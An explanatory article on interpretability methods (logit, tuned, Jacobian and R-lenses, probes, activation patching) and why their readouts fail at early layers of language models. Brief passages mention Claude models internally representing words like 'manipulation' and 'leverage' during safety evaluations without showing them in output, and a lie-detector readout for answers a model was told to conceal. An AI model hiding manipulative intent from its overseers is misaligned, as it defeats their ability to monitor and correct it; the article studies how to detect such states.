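# Why interpretability readouts fail at some layers of a language model, and what the failures show

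## How researchers read the layers of a language model

A large language model is a neural network that predicts what comes next in a text. It computes the prediction in a series of steps called layers, often several dozen, and each layer produces a long list of numbers for every word or word fragment in the text. Interpretability researchers try to work out what these numbers represent by decoding them into words, training small classifiers on them, or copying them from one run of the model into another to see how the output changes. A readout is any method that turns these numbers into something a person can interpret.

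A readout can show things that the model's text leaves out. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) decoded the intermediate layers of Anthropic's Claude models during safety evaluations and found words such as "leverage", "manipulation" and "panic", sometimes when the output showed no sign of them.

The words a researcher decodes from a layer depend heavily on its depth in the model. In the early layers, roughly the first third, the decoded words are often noise. In the middle layers they can be very informative, and in the late layers, roughly the last tenth, they mostly predict the next word of the output. Researchers disagree about why the early readouts fail. The answer affects what researchers can conclude from a reading at one layer about what the model does or doesn't represent there.

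### From a prompt to a prediction

*How might LLMs store facts* (Sanderson and Sun, 2024), a lesson for lay readers, uses the prompt "Michael Jordan plays the sport of". A model that continues it with "basketball" must have stored the link between the person and the sport somewhere in its parameters.

A tokenizer first splits the text into tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words. Common words usually get one token each, so this prompt has six. Rarer words often need several. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026), a paper on teaching interpretability methods to non-experts, reports that Meta's Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct needs four tokens for "Colosseum". The model then looks up each token in a table, called the embedding, to get a vector, which is a list of numbers. The length of the list is fixed within a model but varies between models. Qwen3.6-27B, an open model from Alibaba,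 has 64 layers and keeps 5,120 numbers at each token position, according to *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts*, a public collection of readout tools.

From here on the model carries one vector per token position through all its layers. This vector is the residual stream. Each layer changes it only by adding to it, and the additions come from two components:

- The attention block moves information between positions. At each position it computes a set of weights over that position and the earlier ones, and adds a weighted mixture of what it extracts from them. It has no access to later positions.
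- The feed-forward block works on each position separately. It expands the vector into a larger space, applies a nonlinear function and maps the result back to the original length. Much of a model's recall of facts seems to happen here.

If $h_\ell$ is the residual stream after layer $\ell$, and $a_\ell$ and $m_\ell$ are the outputs of that layer's attention and feed-forward blocks, then

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + a_\ell + m_\ell .$$

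Applying this repeatedly, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) do in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, gives a running sum:

$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} (a_k + m_k).$$

The state after layer 10 is therefore the sum of the embedding and twenty vectors. A layer can remove something from that state only by adding a vector that cancels it.

After the last layer, $L$, the model converts the vector into a prediction. A final normalization rescales it to a standard size, so that its direction counts for more than its length. The unembedding, a matrix written $W_U$, then turns it into one score per token in the vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

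$$p = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(h_L)\big).$$

$W_U$ contains one vector for every token, and a token's score is the dot product of that vector with the normalized state. A token tends to score high when the state points in the direction of the token's vector. The model does this at every position, so it also predicts what follows "Michael Jordan". To generate more than one token, it picks a token from the distribution at the last position, appends it to the text and runs again.

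Researchers partly know what these parts do with this prompt. In *Fact Finding*, a series of posts from December 2023, Google DeepMind's interpretability team traced prompts of this form through Pythia 2.8B, a small open model. The team used 1,500 athletes who play baseball, basketball or American football, and kept only those for whom the model gave the right sport a probability above 50%.

Many people are named Michael and many are named Jordan, so the model has to combine the two tokens before it can recall anything about Michael Jordan. In layers 0 and 1 (Pythia's layers count from zero), attention brings information about "Michael" into the vector at the position of "Jordan". The feed-forward blocks of layers 2 to 6 then add information about the person the two tokens name, including his sport. By layer 6, a linear classifier applied at that position picks the right sport about 90% of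 the time, and its accuracy has largely levelled off by around layer 8. The surrounding sentence hardly matters, since the classifier still did fairly well when the team gave the model only an athlete's name.

Information about the sport then has to move from "Jordan" to "of", the last position, where the model predicts the sport. This happens much later. Each attention block has several heads that work in parallel. A few of these heads, most importantly one in layer 16, read from the name position and add a vector at the last position that directly raises the score of "basketball". As a check, the team replaced everything the model computes at the name position from layer 16 onwards with a fixed linear map, built from that one head's weights and the unembedding. Accuracy on the three sports fell only from 100% to 98%.

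This result comes from three-year-old work on one kind of fact in one small model, but it shows why a claim about a layer also needs a token position. The sport is available at "Jordan" by about layer 6, while the attention head that does most to bring it to "of" is in layer 16.

### Lenses, probes and patches

The residual stream vector has the same length at every layer, so a researcher can feed the vector from layer 10 into a component built for layer 64, and the computation will run. But the result may not mean anything, because training only rewards the model for having a usable vector at the final layer.

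A lens converts a model's internal state at a given layer into scores for the words in its vocabulary. The logit lens, which dates from 2020, applies the model's own final normalization and unembedding directly to that state, skipping the remaining layers. The tuned lens first passes the state through a learned affine map (a matrix multiplication plus a constant shift). Each layer has its own map, trained to match the model's final prediction. Gurnee and colleagues introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, whose map is the average linear effect of a layer on the model's present and future outputs. They computed this average over a thousand samples of text. The computation requires a backward pass, which runs from the output back towards the input. The R-lens changes the backward pass to reduce the build-up of error over many layers.

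The logit lens, tuned lens, J-lens and R-lens all return a ranked list of tokens. The logit lens and the tuned lens estimate the next token, while the J-lens and the R-lens pick out words that the state would make the model more likely to produce, now or later, on average over many contexts. When Gurnee and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to "Count to five and introspect deeply", the J-lens returned "halfway" and "done" while the model was counting, although neither word was in the prompt or the reply.

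A probe serves a narrower purpose: to find out whether a chosen property can be predicted from a state. The researcher decides on the property (the athlete's sport, say), collects states from one layer along with the right labels, and trains a small classifier on them. In the usual linear case the classifier computes

$$\hat{y} = g(W h_\ell + b),$$

where $W$ and $b$ come from training and $g$ turns the result into a prediction. If it does well on examples outside its training set, the property is predictable from that layer. A probe learns its own directions from the data, so it can succeed on a state that looks like gibberish through the unembedding. On the other hand, it covers only what the researcher thought to label, and Barez and colleagues stress that good accuracy doesn't establish that the model uses the property for anything.

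Researchers test whether a model uses the information in an activation by intervening on it. In activation patching, they copy an activation from one run of the model into another and measure how the output changes. Lincroft and colleagues give an example with two prompts, one about the Eiffel Tower, whose continuation is "Paris", and one about the Colosseum, whose continuation is "Rome". The model processes each prompt once, then processes the Colosseum prompt again with the vector at one layer and position replaced by its counterpart from the Eiffel Tower run. If the answer changes to "Paris", that vector was enough to carry the difference between the two prompts. If the answer stays "Rome", the information that mattered was somewhere else.

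In their demonstration, the researchers copied the layer-20 state at "Tower" into another prompt, and the prediction changed from "Rome" to "Paris". The logit lens had ranked "France" first for that state and "Paris" third. So the lens's top word for a state can differ from the word the model predicts when that state is copied into another prompt.

Patching can also replace the output of a single component. Google DeepMind's team found the important head in layer 16 by replacing each component's output, one at a time, with its output for an athlete who plays a different sport, and measuring how much the scores for the two sports changed.

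Most studies of this kind report results in one of a few measures. Token rank is a token's place in the list that a lens returns, with rank 1 at the top. KL divergence, $\sum_x p(x)\log\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$, measures how far a distribution $q$ is from a reference distribution $p$ and is zero when they are identical. *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (Lad et al., 2024) uses it to compare a layer's prediction with the model's final one. Perplexity measures how well predictions fit real text, and a perplexity of 20 means that the model does about as well as an even guess among 20 tokens.

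### Disagreement about layers

Researchers who apply several of these methods to one model often get different answers about the layer at which it has computed something. *J-Space* (2026), an explainer published on Hugging Face, gives an example using Google's Gemma-3-4b, which has 34 layers. The prompt is "FACT: the animal that spins webs has", which could sensibly continue with "eight legs". The model presumably has to identify the spider first, which makes "spider" an intermediate concept, meaning one that the model must compute to reach the answer but that appears in neither the input nor the output. With the logit lens, "spider" shows up only after layer 26. With the J-lens, "spiders" appears at layer 21 and ranks first from layer 22 to layer 24. This is a single prompt, but both methods decode the same underlying computation, so the difference comes from the decoding.

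Probes often succeed at earlier layers than lenses. The clearest comparison comes from TabPFN, a transformer that predicts values in tables rather than text. *TabPFN Through The Looking Glass* (2026) reports tests of the model on simple arithmetic relations such as $z = a + b \cdot c$. A linear probe recovered $z$ very accurately at layer 5, but the logit lens converged on the right value only around layer 8.

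The language model Minerva-7B shows a similar pattern, with a wider gap. According to *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026), a probe that separates true from false premises worked best at layer 10, about a third of the way through the model, where its accuracy was 77%. Its accuracy was 61% in the later band of layers, where the signal becomes readable as words. A researcher would have chosen layer 10 if they relied on the probe and the later band if they relied on a lens.

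These results need not contradict each other, because a probe may well be able to predict a property from a state several layers before a lens finds a word for it. This doesn't explain every disagreement, though, since lenses designed to answer the same question can differ even more sharply. *R-lens: making J-lens more faithful on early layers* (2026) compares the R-lens and the J-lens on the prompt "The athlete Michael Jordan plays the sport of". At the token "Jordan", "basketball" appears at layer 4 with the R-lens and at layer 20 with the J-lens. Both lenses rank words by how far the state promotes them in present and future outputs, so the sixteen-layer gap comes entirely from their different rules for the backward pass.

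Researchers have offered three main explanations for why readouts fail in early layers, and more than one could be true. The first is basis mismatch, in which the content is already present but lies along different directions than at the final layer, so the unembedding decodes it wrongly. The second is that early layers are still detokenizing, or joining word fragments into representations of whole words or names, and so contain little to read out. The third is that the reading method's approximation of the later layers may break down, for instance through accumulated error, even where the content is present.

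## What the logit lens shows at each depth

The logit lens is the simplest way to turn an intermediate layer into words because it needs no training and uses only parts the model already has. Most newer lenses try to correct a specific fault in this method.

### What the lens leaves out

Because the residual stream is a running sum, the final state equals any intermediate state plus everything that the later layers add:

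$$h_L = h_\ell + \sum_{k=\ell+1}^{L} (a_k + m_k).$$

The model's actual scores for the next token are therefore

$$W_U\,\mathrm{norm}\Big(h_\ell + \sum_{k=\ell+1}^{L} (a_k + m_k)\Big).$$

Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, derive the logit lens by setting the whole sum to zero:

$$\mathrm{LogitLens}(h_\ell) = W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(h_\ell).$$

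At the last layer, the logit lens leaves nothing out and gives the model's real prediction. One layer earlier, the lens leaves out the two vectors that the last layer adds. At layer 4 of a 32-layer model, it leaves out 56 vectors from later layers, and the reading is useful only if those vectors mostly refine a prediction already present at layer 4.

The blogger nostalgebraist, who introduced the lens in the 2020 post *interpreting GPT*, gave two reasons to expect each layer to change the state only slightly. A layer outputs its input plus a learned change, so it can easily leave the state almost as it was. Training also usually penalizes large weights, which favours many small changes over a few big ones. But neither reason guarantees that the lens will work. Nostalgebraist pointed out that a model could rotate the state at every layer and still make exactly the same predictions, and the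 lens would then return nonsense.

Belrose and colleagues found some support for gradual refinement in Pythia 6.9B. When they skipped each of its 32 layers in turn, only skipping the first did much damage. They also found that each layer's update nearly always points slightly in a direction that reduces the prediction error. These results make it reasonable to ignore an update or two near the output, but they are much weaker support for reading layer 4, because the experiment removed only one layer at a time and the lens drops all the later layers at once.

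Replacing the missing updates with zero is also somewhat arbitrary. If the later layers add roughly the same vector whatever the text, the unembedding was trained on inputs that include that vector, and leaving it out produces a kind of input that never occurred in training.

### GPT-2 in 2020

Nostalgebraist tried the lens on the 48-layer version of GPT-2, using part of the GPT-3 paper's abstract as the input text. Very early layers sometimes gave nonsense, such as "Garland". Later layers gave shallow guesses with the right part of speech or register, then better guesses, which the remaining layers refined. After "an aut", for example, the lens returned "oreceptor" at earlier layers and "oregressive", which completes "autoregressive", at later ones. These stages were rough, and some positions skipped some of them.

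By the middle layers, the lens usually ranked the model's final prediction among the top candidates. In one exception, a text repeated the phrase "when people say plasma". The model correctly predicted the second "plasma", but the lens ranked the word low until the very last layers.

Nostalgebraist found that the decoded tokens almost never matched the input, even after the first layer. The expectation had been that early layers would resemble the input and late layers the output, with a gradual change in between. According to an addition to the post, some trace of the input did remain, since the input token often ranked in the hundreds or thousands out of a vocabulary of about 50,000.

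The logit lens works better on GPT-2 than on some other models. In 2021 nostalgebraist found that it extracted little of use from GPT-Neo, EleutherAI's open replication of GPT-3. A 2026 forum post by a self-described beginner, *j lens a failed replication on gpt 2*, confirms that the lens works well on the smallest version of GPT-2. Over 60 prompts, the median rank of the model's own next token was between 1 and 43 at every layer tested.

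### Four kinds of failure

The most familiar failure is noise, where the top tokens have no visible connection to the text. In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025) described this noise more precisely by sorting the vocabularies of several open models by how often each token occurs in English Wikipedia. In early layers, the logit lens's top token was usually outside the thousand most frequent. These rarer tokens make up only 35–40% of running text but nearly all of the vocabulary, so drawing tokens at random from the vocabulary would give much the same result.

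A second failure, which is easier to recognize, is that the lens returns the input token. Belrose and colleagues found that in more than half of the layers of BLOOM and OPT-125M, two open models from 2022, the top token was often the one the model had just read. Such a readout is legible, but it doesn't show what the layers have added, and it isn't a plausible continuation of the text. Researchers can detect this failure by comparing the top token with the input token at the same position.

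The third failure is a steady bias towards some tokens, which a single reading can't reveal. To measure it, Belrose and colleagues averaged the lens's probability for each token over a large body of text and compared this with the final layer's average. A layer with less information than the final one could still match it on average, just as a forecaster who knows little about tomorrow can still predict rain at the right overall rate. At most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, the KL divergence between the two averages was 4 to 5 bits. By comparison, the final predictions of Pythia 160M and the much larger Pythia 12B differ by only 0.0068 bits on the same measure.

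Gupta and colleagues found that in Pythia-6.9B, the logit lens gives frequent tokens far too little probability in early layers, and that the gap shrinks with depth. The missing average update could cause this bias, since it would shift every reading at a given layer in the same direction.

Token frequency can also make a lens look better than it is. In GPT-2 small, the final step adds a constant that favours common tokens to every reading. *j lens a failed replication on gpt 2* reports that subtracting this constant worsened the logit lens's median rank at layer 0 from 43 to 910. So part of the lens's apparent success in GPT-2's first layers comes from favouring common tokens, which are a safe guess in any context.

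Bias and noise can be hard to tell apart on one prompt. *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (2025) applies the logit lens to a model that runs the same four blocks repeatedly. On the first pass, the lens decoded the output of three blocks as spaces, tabs and heading marks, and the output of the fourth as words such as "heavier", "colleges" and "coloured", which would look like noise in a single example. However, nearly the same five tokens appeared in all three examples listed for the fourth block, which suggests that the readout was biased and hardly depended on the input.

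The fourth failure occurs near the output, where the logit lens is most accurate. As the final layers prepare the next token, intermediate concepts drop out of the readout. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al.) describes this using the Jacobian lens. In the paper's counting example, words related to introspection ranked near the top until the last few layers, where the predicted next token replaced them.

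The logit lens can show the same change. In *The Latin Substrate*, Gurgurov, Saji and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-2-13B to write the Malayalam word for "tiger" in Devanagari, the script used for Hindi. From about layer 20 of 40, the lens returned pieces of the word in Latin letters ("ka", "adu", "va"), and in later layers it returned the Devanagari output. These later readouts correctly predict what the model will write next, but they don't show how the model got there.

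### Shared and separate embeddings

A model's embeddings may affect whether its early layers produce an echo or noise. Some models use the same matrix for the input embedding and the unembedding, which is called weight tying, while others learn two separate matrices.

The embedding of the input token stays in the running sum unless a later layer cancels it. With tied embeddings, the unembedding computes the input token's score as the dot product of the state with that same vector. A vector's dot product with itself is its squared length, so whatever remains of the embedding raises that score, and the lens tends to return the input token.

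This link largely disappears when the input and output matrices are separate. Lopardo, Harish and colleagues compared each token's input vector with its output vector in two untied models (*Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space*, 2026). The average cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.012 in OLMo-1B and −0.001 in Pythia-2.8B. What remains of the embedding therefore has almost no effect on the input token's own score. It still affects other tokens' scores, but not necessarily in a meaningful way, so the result would look like noise.

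This account is an inference from the geometry, since Lopardo and colleagues measured the matrices and not how often a lens echoes the input. Tying the matrices also isn't sufficient. GPT-2 uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, and applying the lens directly to its embeddings returns the input token, but the echo mostly vanishes after the first layer. The early layers' changes to the embedding must therefore matter too.

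Lopardo and colleagues compared a tied and an untied version of OLMo-1B and found that tying the input and output embeddings made early layers harder to read, although a tied model starts and ends in the same space. At the input, even the tuned lens gave a prediction about 9.2 bits from the model's final one in the tied version, against 7.0 in the untied version, and the gap narrowed only gradually with depth.

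Their explanation is that training shapes the shared matrix mainly for its output role. Early in training, about 70% of the learning signal reaching the matrix came from its use in prediction. The finished matrix also resembled the untied model's output matrix more than its input matrix (0.72 against 0.53, after aligning them with a linear map). If so, the early layers of a tied model have to start from vectors shaped mainly for prediction. The comparison uses one training run of each kind, on different versions of the training data, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

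Current models differ in whether they tie their embeddings, sometimes within a family. According to *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026), Llama-3.2, Gemma-3 and SmolLM2 do, while DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3-32B and OLMo-2 don't. Qwen3 models with up to 4 billion parameters tie them, but those with 8 billion or more don't. A researcher who tests a lens on a small Qwen3 model may therefore see early-layer behaviour that the larger ones don't share.

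### Differences between models

Measurements on newer models still show the lens failing over much of their depth, but they use different tests of success. Singh, Goyal and Sharma (2026), in *A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration*, asked three chat models whether news articles were real or fake, and scored a layer as correct if the lens's top token was the right answer letter, A or B. *Resurfacing Paralinguistic Awareness in Large Audio Language Models* (2026), which studies models that take speech as input, uses a looser test that requires only that the model's final token be among the lens's top three. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) measures how much probability the lens assigns to words related to a behaviour that researchers have deliberately given a model.

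| Model | Earlier layers | Later layers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo-2.7B | No interpretable predictions before layer 21 | Interpretable predictions from layer 21 | Belrose and colleagues |
| Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B (32 layers) | Accuracy near zero until about layer 22 | Accuracy rises, then levels off | Singh and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5-7B (28 layers) | Near zero to a similar relative depth | Accuracy rises, then levels off | Singh and colleagues |
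| Qwen2.5-Omni | 40% accuracy in the middle layers | Rises from layer 21 towards 100% | *Resurfacing Paralinguistic Awareness in Large Audio Language Models* |
| Kimi-Audio | Zero before layer 19 | Rises sharply at layer 21 | *Resurfacing Paralinguistic Awareness in Large Audio Language Models* |
| OLMo (16 layers) | Almost no signal above the noise floor at layer 7 | Often much better at layers 14 and 15 | *The Model Organism Lottery* |

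Because the tests differ, the table can't be used to rank model families by how readable they are. Comparisons within a study are safer. The two audio models differ widely in their middle layers on the same test, while the three chat models become readable at about the same relative depth.

The results may be similar across the chat models partly because of the task. A model is unlikely to rank "A" or "B" first before it has processed the article and the question, so near-zero accuracy in the middle layers could mean either that the lens has failed or that the model hasn't reached an answer yet. In the Pythia experiments with athletes, for instance, a reading at the last position in layer 10 would be unlikely to show the sport, because the head that contributes most to moving it there is in layer 16.

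Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025), in *Steering off Course*, encountered the same ambiguity when they tested DoLa, a method for making models more truthful. DoLa compares the final prediction with a logit-lens prediction from an earlier layer and favours the tokens whose probability rose most between the two. This assumes that factual knowledge builds up gradually with depth. DoLa had worked on the first Llama models, so they tried it on ten models from seven families.

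On a test of truthful answers, accuracy on questions with one correct option rose from 26% to 32% for Llama 7B. Most of the other models did not improve, and Qwen 2 72B fell from 44% to 39%. When the researchers traced the probabilities through the layers, those of correct and incorrect answers both stayed low, then rose sharply at the same layer, which varied from model to model. An earlier layer therefore provided little contrast. Da Silva and colleagues conclude that the assumption of gradual build-up is wrong. Their evidence counts against using the logit lens in this way, but the same pattern would appear if the lens couldn't decode the early layers.

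Model families also differ in how much it helps to read a layer with the input embeddings instead of the unembedding. *LatentLens* (2026) examines language models that take images, which an image encoder converts into vectors and feeds in alongside the text. One of its tests compares these vectors with the model's input embeddings at each layer. This gave an interpretable word for 34–62% of the image vectors in models built on OLMo and 20–50% in those built on Llama 3, but for fewer than 20% in those built on Qwen2. The logit lens, which uses the unembedding, worked only close to the output.

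### Working within the legible layers

Some recent studies deal with these problems by using the logit lens only where its output makes sense. Gurgurov and colleagues measured how often models pass through Latin letters before producing another script. They looked only at the last ten layers, where they had already seen coherent fragments, and counted a fragment only if it ranked first with a probability above 0.1. They found fragments in Latin letters for all five target scripts they tested.

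They used activation patching, not these lens readings, to study what causes a model to choose a script. Replacing the outputs of just five attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B could switch its writing from Latin letters to Devanagari. One of the most important of these heads is in layer 20 of 32, just before the layers they had read with the lens. Using the lens only on legible layers keeps researchers from reading meaning into noise, but it can't show them where a computation begins.

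According to the same study, the tokenizer can also make lens output illegible, regardless of depth. Llama-2's tokenizer has single tokens for Devanagari characters, while Llama-3's splits them into bytes. A lens can only return tokens, so on Llama-3 it returns fragments that a person can't read, even if the model represents the character well. The researchers therefore used Llama-2 for their illustration.

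Singh and colleagues also draw their conclusions from the upper layers, because the top token in the middle layers was often an ordinary word instead of an answer letter. Their main results held when they repeated the analysis using only the probabilities of A and B, rescaled to add up to one. This second measure can mislead in lower layers, because it produces a choice between A and B even when the lens can't decode anything from the state. Researchers can see that failure more easily when they use the full vocabulary.

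A bigger risk is that a researcher will mistake the first legible layer for the start of the computation. *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026) traces how a model gets from "best" to its opposite, "worst". With the raw unembedding, the relevant steps appear only in the last few layers, 9 to 11, and everything earlier looks like noise. With a learned linear map at each layer, the steps become visible six layers earlier. Across the middle of the model, the map raised decoding accuracy from 5–8% to 30–36%. The model was the same in both cases, so the apparent late start came from the logit lens.

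## The view that early layers hold the content in different coordinates

A toy model has a vocabulary of two words and a residual stream of two numbers. The unembedding's vector for "cat" is (1, 0) and its vector for "dog" is (0, 1), so the first number of the final state is the score for "cat" and the second is the score for "dog". One intermediate layer represents the same words with every direction turned by 90 degrees, so it stores "cat" as (0, 1) and "dog" as (−1, 0).

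The logit lens applies the unembedding to these states as they are. Leaving normalization aside, a stored "cat" gets scores of 0 for "cat" and 1 for "dog", which softmax turns into a 73% probability of "dog". A stored "dog" gets −1 and 0, which is again a 73% probability of "dog". The lens returns the same answer for both animals, and a researcher could easily conclude that the layer contains nothing about which animal it is. Turning the states back by 90 degrees recovers both:

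$$\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\-1&0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0\\1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix},\qquad \begin{pmatrix}0&1\\-1&0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}-1\\0\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0\\1\end{pmatrix}.$$

If the layer instead stores (0, 1) for both animals, no map can repair the readout, because a map gives the same output whenever it gets the same input. The best map gives each animal a probability equal to its share of the examples. If 60% of the examples are cats, it always gives "cat" a probability of 60%.

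The content can also be present in a form that no linear map can extract. Suppose the layer stores "cat" as either (1, 1) or (−1, −1), and "dog" as either (1, −1) or (−1, 1). No rotation, stretch or shift separates the two, but a later feed-forward block could. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) describes the same limit in real models. An attention head scores low, even with a learned linear correction, if its output favours the answer only after a later feed-forward block has processed it.

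According to the basis mismatch view, early readouts are noisy mostly because directions are turned, as in the first example, so a suitable linear map should remove much of the noise.

### Why a model would use other directions

Training fixes the meaning of directions only at the output, so an earlier layer can write along any directions that the later layers can use.

In *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, Oskin (2026) tested how much freedom this leaves by training 12-layer models the size of GPT-2 small with a fixed rotation inserted partway through. Twenty-five runs with thirteen different rotations all reached the same quality. Two ordinary models that differed only in their random seed also stored concepts along unrelated directions, about 90 degrees apart, even after Oskin aligned their output directions. The coordinates in the middle of these models therefore seem arbitrary.

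The middle layers may also keep content out of the unembedding's output directions because attention averages vectors across positions. If those vectors pointed along the output directions, each position's prediction would leak into its neighbours'. To test this, Oskin rotated these vectors 10 degrees towards the output directions, which damaged next-token prediction 64 times as much as a random rotation of the same size. When each position kept its own rotated vector instead of averaging it with others, the ratio fell to 1.05, so the averaging caused almost all of the extra damage.

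The models are small, and the effect weakens with larger turns. At 40 degrees the ratio was down to 16, because a turn that large does harm in any direction. Still, the experiment provides a previously missing explanation of why training would favour basis mismatch.

### How the tuned lens works

The tuned lens is the standard attempt to undo the mismatch. Belrose and colleagues built it in two steps. They first added a constant vector $b_\ell$ to the state, to stand in for the average of the updates that the logit lens leaves out. They then added a matrix $A_\ell$ that can turn, stretch and combine directions:

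$$\mathrm{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell)=W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(A_\ell h_\ell+b_\ell).$$

In the example of the cat and the dog, $A_\ell$ would be the 90-degree turn and $b_\ell$ would be zero. The model's own weights stay frozen. If $p$ is the model's final distribution over the next token and $q_\ell$ is the distribution that the lens gives at layer $\ell$, training looks for

$$\min_{A_\ell,\,b_\ell}\ \mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q_\ell)\big],$$

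where the average runs over many positions in ordinary text.

Belrose and colleagues train the map to reproduce the model's own prediction, mistakes included, rather than the token that actually comes next. Suppose a model wrongly predicts "baseball" for a basketball player, but some pattern in layer 10 happens to correlate with basketball. A map trained on the true text would learn to use that pattern, and the lens would then return "basketball" even though the model doesn't use that pattern to make its prediction. A map trained on the model's predictions can still learn to guess them from indirect clues, and researchers disagree about how much this affects its early-layer readings. Gupta and colleagues consider those readings a fair reflection of what the layers contain.

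Each map starts as the identity, so before training the tuned lens is the same as the logit lens. Belrose and colleagues trained the maps for 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each, about 65 million tokens in total. Where they could, they used held-out text from the model's own training corpus, and they evaluated the lens on a separate slice. Training a full set of maps took under an hour on eight GPUs.

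They kept the model's unembedding and trained only the map in front of it, partly to save parameters. For a residual stream of 5,120 numbers, each map has about 26 million weights. A new unembedding for each layer would need 5,120 weights per vocabulary token, which comes to more than 1.2 billion for a vocabulary of 250,000 tokens, and some vocabularies are larger. When they tried learning new unembeddings, training took much longer and the predictions were often worse.

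### The original evidence

The 2023 experiments are still the fullest test of the tuned lens, though the models they used are now old and mostly small. The tuned lens had much lower perplexity than the logit lens at every depth, and it worked on BLOOM and GPT-Neo, where the logit lens largely failed. It also removed most of the logit lens's bias towards particular tokens.

Better predictions alone don't show that the coordinates change, since any trained map with millions of weights should beat an untrained one. Belrose and colleagues therefore looked for the change directly. For each layer of Pythia 12B they computed a covariance matrix, which records how much each coordinate of the state varies across tokens and which coordinates vary together. They compared two layers' matrices $C_1$ and $C_2$ with a cosine similarity,

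$$\frac{\langle C_1,C_2\rangle_F}{\|C_1\|_F\,\|C_2\|_F},$$

which treats each matrix as one long list of numbers and equals 1 when the two lists are proportional.

At first the comparison mainly showed a sudden break at layer 4, where two outlier dimensions appear with values so large that they dominate the whole matrix. After the researchers removed these dimensions, the similarity between layers declined smoothly with the distance between them, a pattern they call representational drift. The final layer's covariance often differed sharply even from that of the layers just before it, which would help explain why the logit lens's output can stay unreadable until very late in the network.

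Covariance is an indirect measure of coordinates because it shows which directions vary most but not what they represent. For example, negating every state would flip the sign of every score but leave the covariance unchanged.

In a second, more direct experiment, the researchers took the map trained for one layer, applied it at another, and measured how much the prediction error rose. This increase, which they call the transfer penalty, was small between neighbouring layers and grew as the layers' covariances became less alike, with a rank correlation of −0.78. We would expect this pattern if either the coordinates or the content changed a little at each layer, so the correlation doesn't show which one changes.

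A map trained on layers with the outlier dimensions did badly on layers without them, while the transfer penalty was smaller in the other direction. Presumably the map had learned to correct for two huge values and applied the same correction to layers that lacked them.

Fine-tuning a model for chat seems to leave the coordinates mostly in place. A lens trained on LLaMA 13B also worked on Vicuna 13B, a chat model fine-tuned from it. On general text, its KL divergence from Vicuna's output was at most 0.3 bits per byte higher than that of a lens trained on Vicuna itself, and on chat data the two lenses did not differ significantly.

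The last test was a causal one, to check whether the tuned lens could be making good predictions from patterns that the model doesn't use. Belrose and colleagues found the directions that most affected the lens's output at layer 18 of Pythia 410M, which has 24 layers. They erased each direction in turn by replacing the state's component along it with its average over the data, then ran the rest of the model and measured how much its output changed. Directions that strongly affected the lens also strongly affected the model, with a rank correlation of 0.89, and they found no direction that had a large effect on the lens but a small one on the model.

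Layer 18 is three quarters of the way through the network, so this result only weakly supports trusting the lens at layer 3. A related test covered every layer of the smaller Pythia 160M. The researchers replaced the values along the directions most important to the lens with values from another text, then checked whether the lens's output and the model's output changed in the same way. The changes matched somewhat better for the tuned lens than for the logit lens at all depths, but the match was weaker in earlier layers for both lenses.

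### Outlier dimensions and normalization

Outlier dimensions can spoil a readout even when the rest of the content lies along the right directions, because every lens normalizes the hidden state before applying the unembedding.

The sizes involved can be extreme. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) found values of around 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, whereas in Llama-3-8B and OLMo-2-7B the largest values rose gradually and reached only 30 to 40 in the final layers. The residual stream of Qwen2.5-1.5B has 1,536 coordinates. Suppose, for illustration, that one of them is 8,000 and all the others are about 1. A typical normalization divides the state by its root mean square, which here is about

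$$\frac{8000}{\sqrt{1536}}\approx 204.$$

After this step, the outlier is about 39 and every other coordinate is about 0.005. A token's score now depends almost entirely on its unembedding vector's value at the outlier coordinate. The same few tokens will score highest whatever the text is about, much as in the biased readouts of the logit lens.

The model avoids this problem if its later layers shrink the outlier before the output, or if the unembedding gives little weight to that coordinate. The lens skips the later layers, so it avoids the problem only in the second case. Because outliers appear at particular layers, the readout can get suddenly worse from one layer to the next without a matching loss of content.

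*Model Internal Sleuthing* found that in models with large values in their middle layers, one or two directions accounted for 50–90% of the variation in the states there. In models without such values, it took hundreds of directions. This concentration affects any method that compares states by distance or dot product, including some probes.

Researchers have a partial account of why outliers start where they do. *Which the Eye Fears* (2026) describes a proposal that early feed-forward blocks amplify one particular direction, so an input aligned with it comes out enormously enlarged. Outliers also seem hard to prevent by changing the architecture. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) reports that, in small models, the same coordinate was the largest outlier in 54% of layers at 160 million parameters and in 92% at 290 million. Giving the larger model a separate channel reserved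 for its output shrank the outlier in that channel but didn't remove it. The remaining outlier was tied to the first token, which suggests that researchers should at least check whether that position is distorting their averages.

The correction can be as simple as standardizing the activations, which means subtracting each coordinate's average and dividing by its typical spread so that no coordinate dominates through size alone. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) describes a readout meant to identify an answer the model has been told to conceal. On Gemma-3, the readout's score rose from 0.389 on raw activations to 0.735 on standardized ones. The standardized version also used a different kind of classifier, so standardizing may not account for the whole gain.

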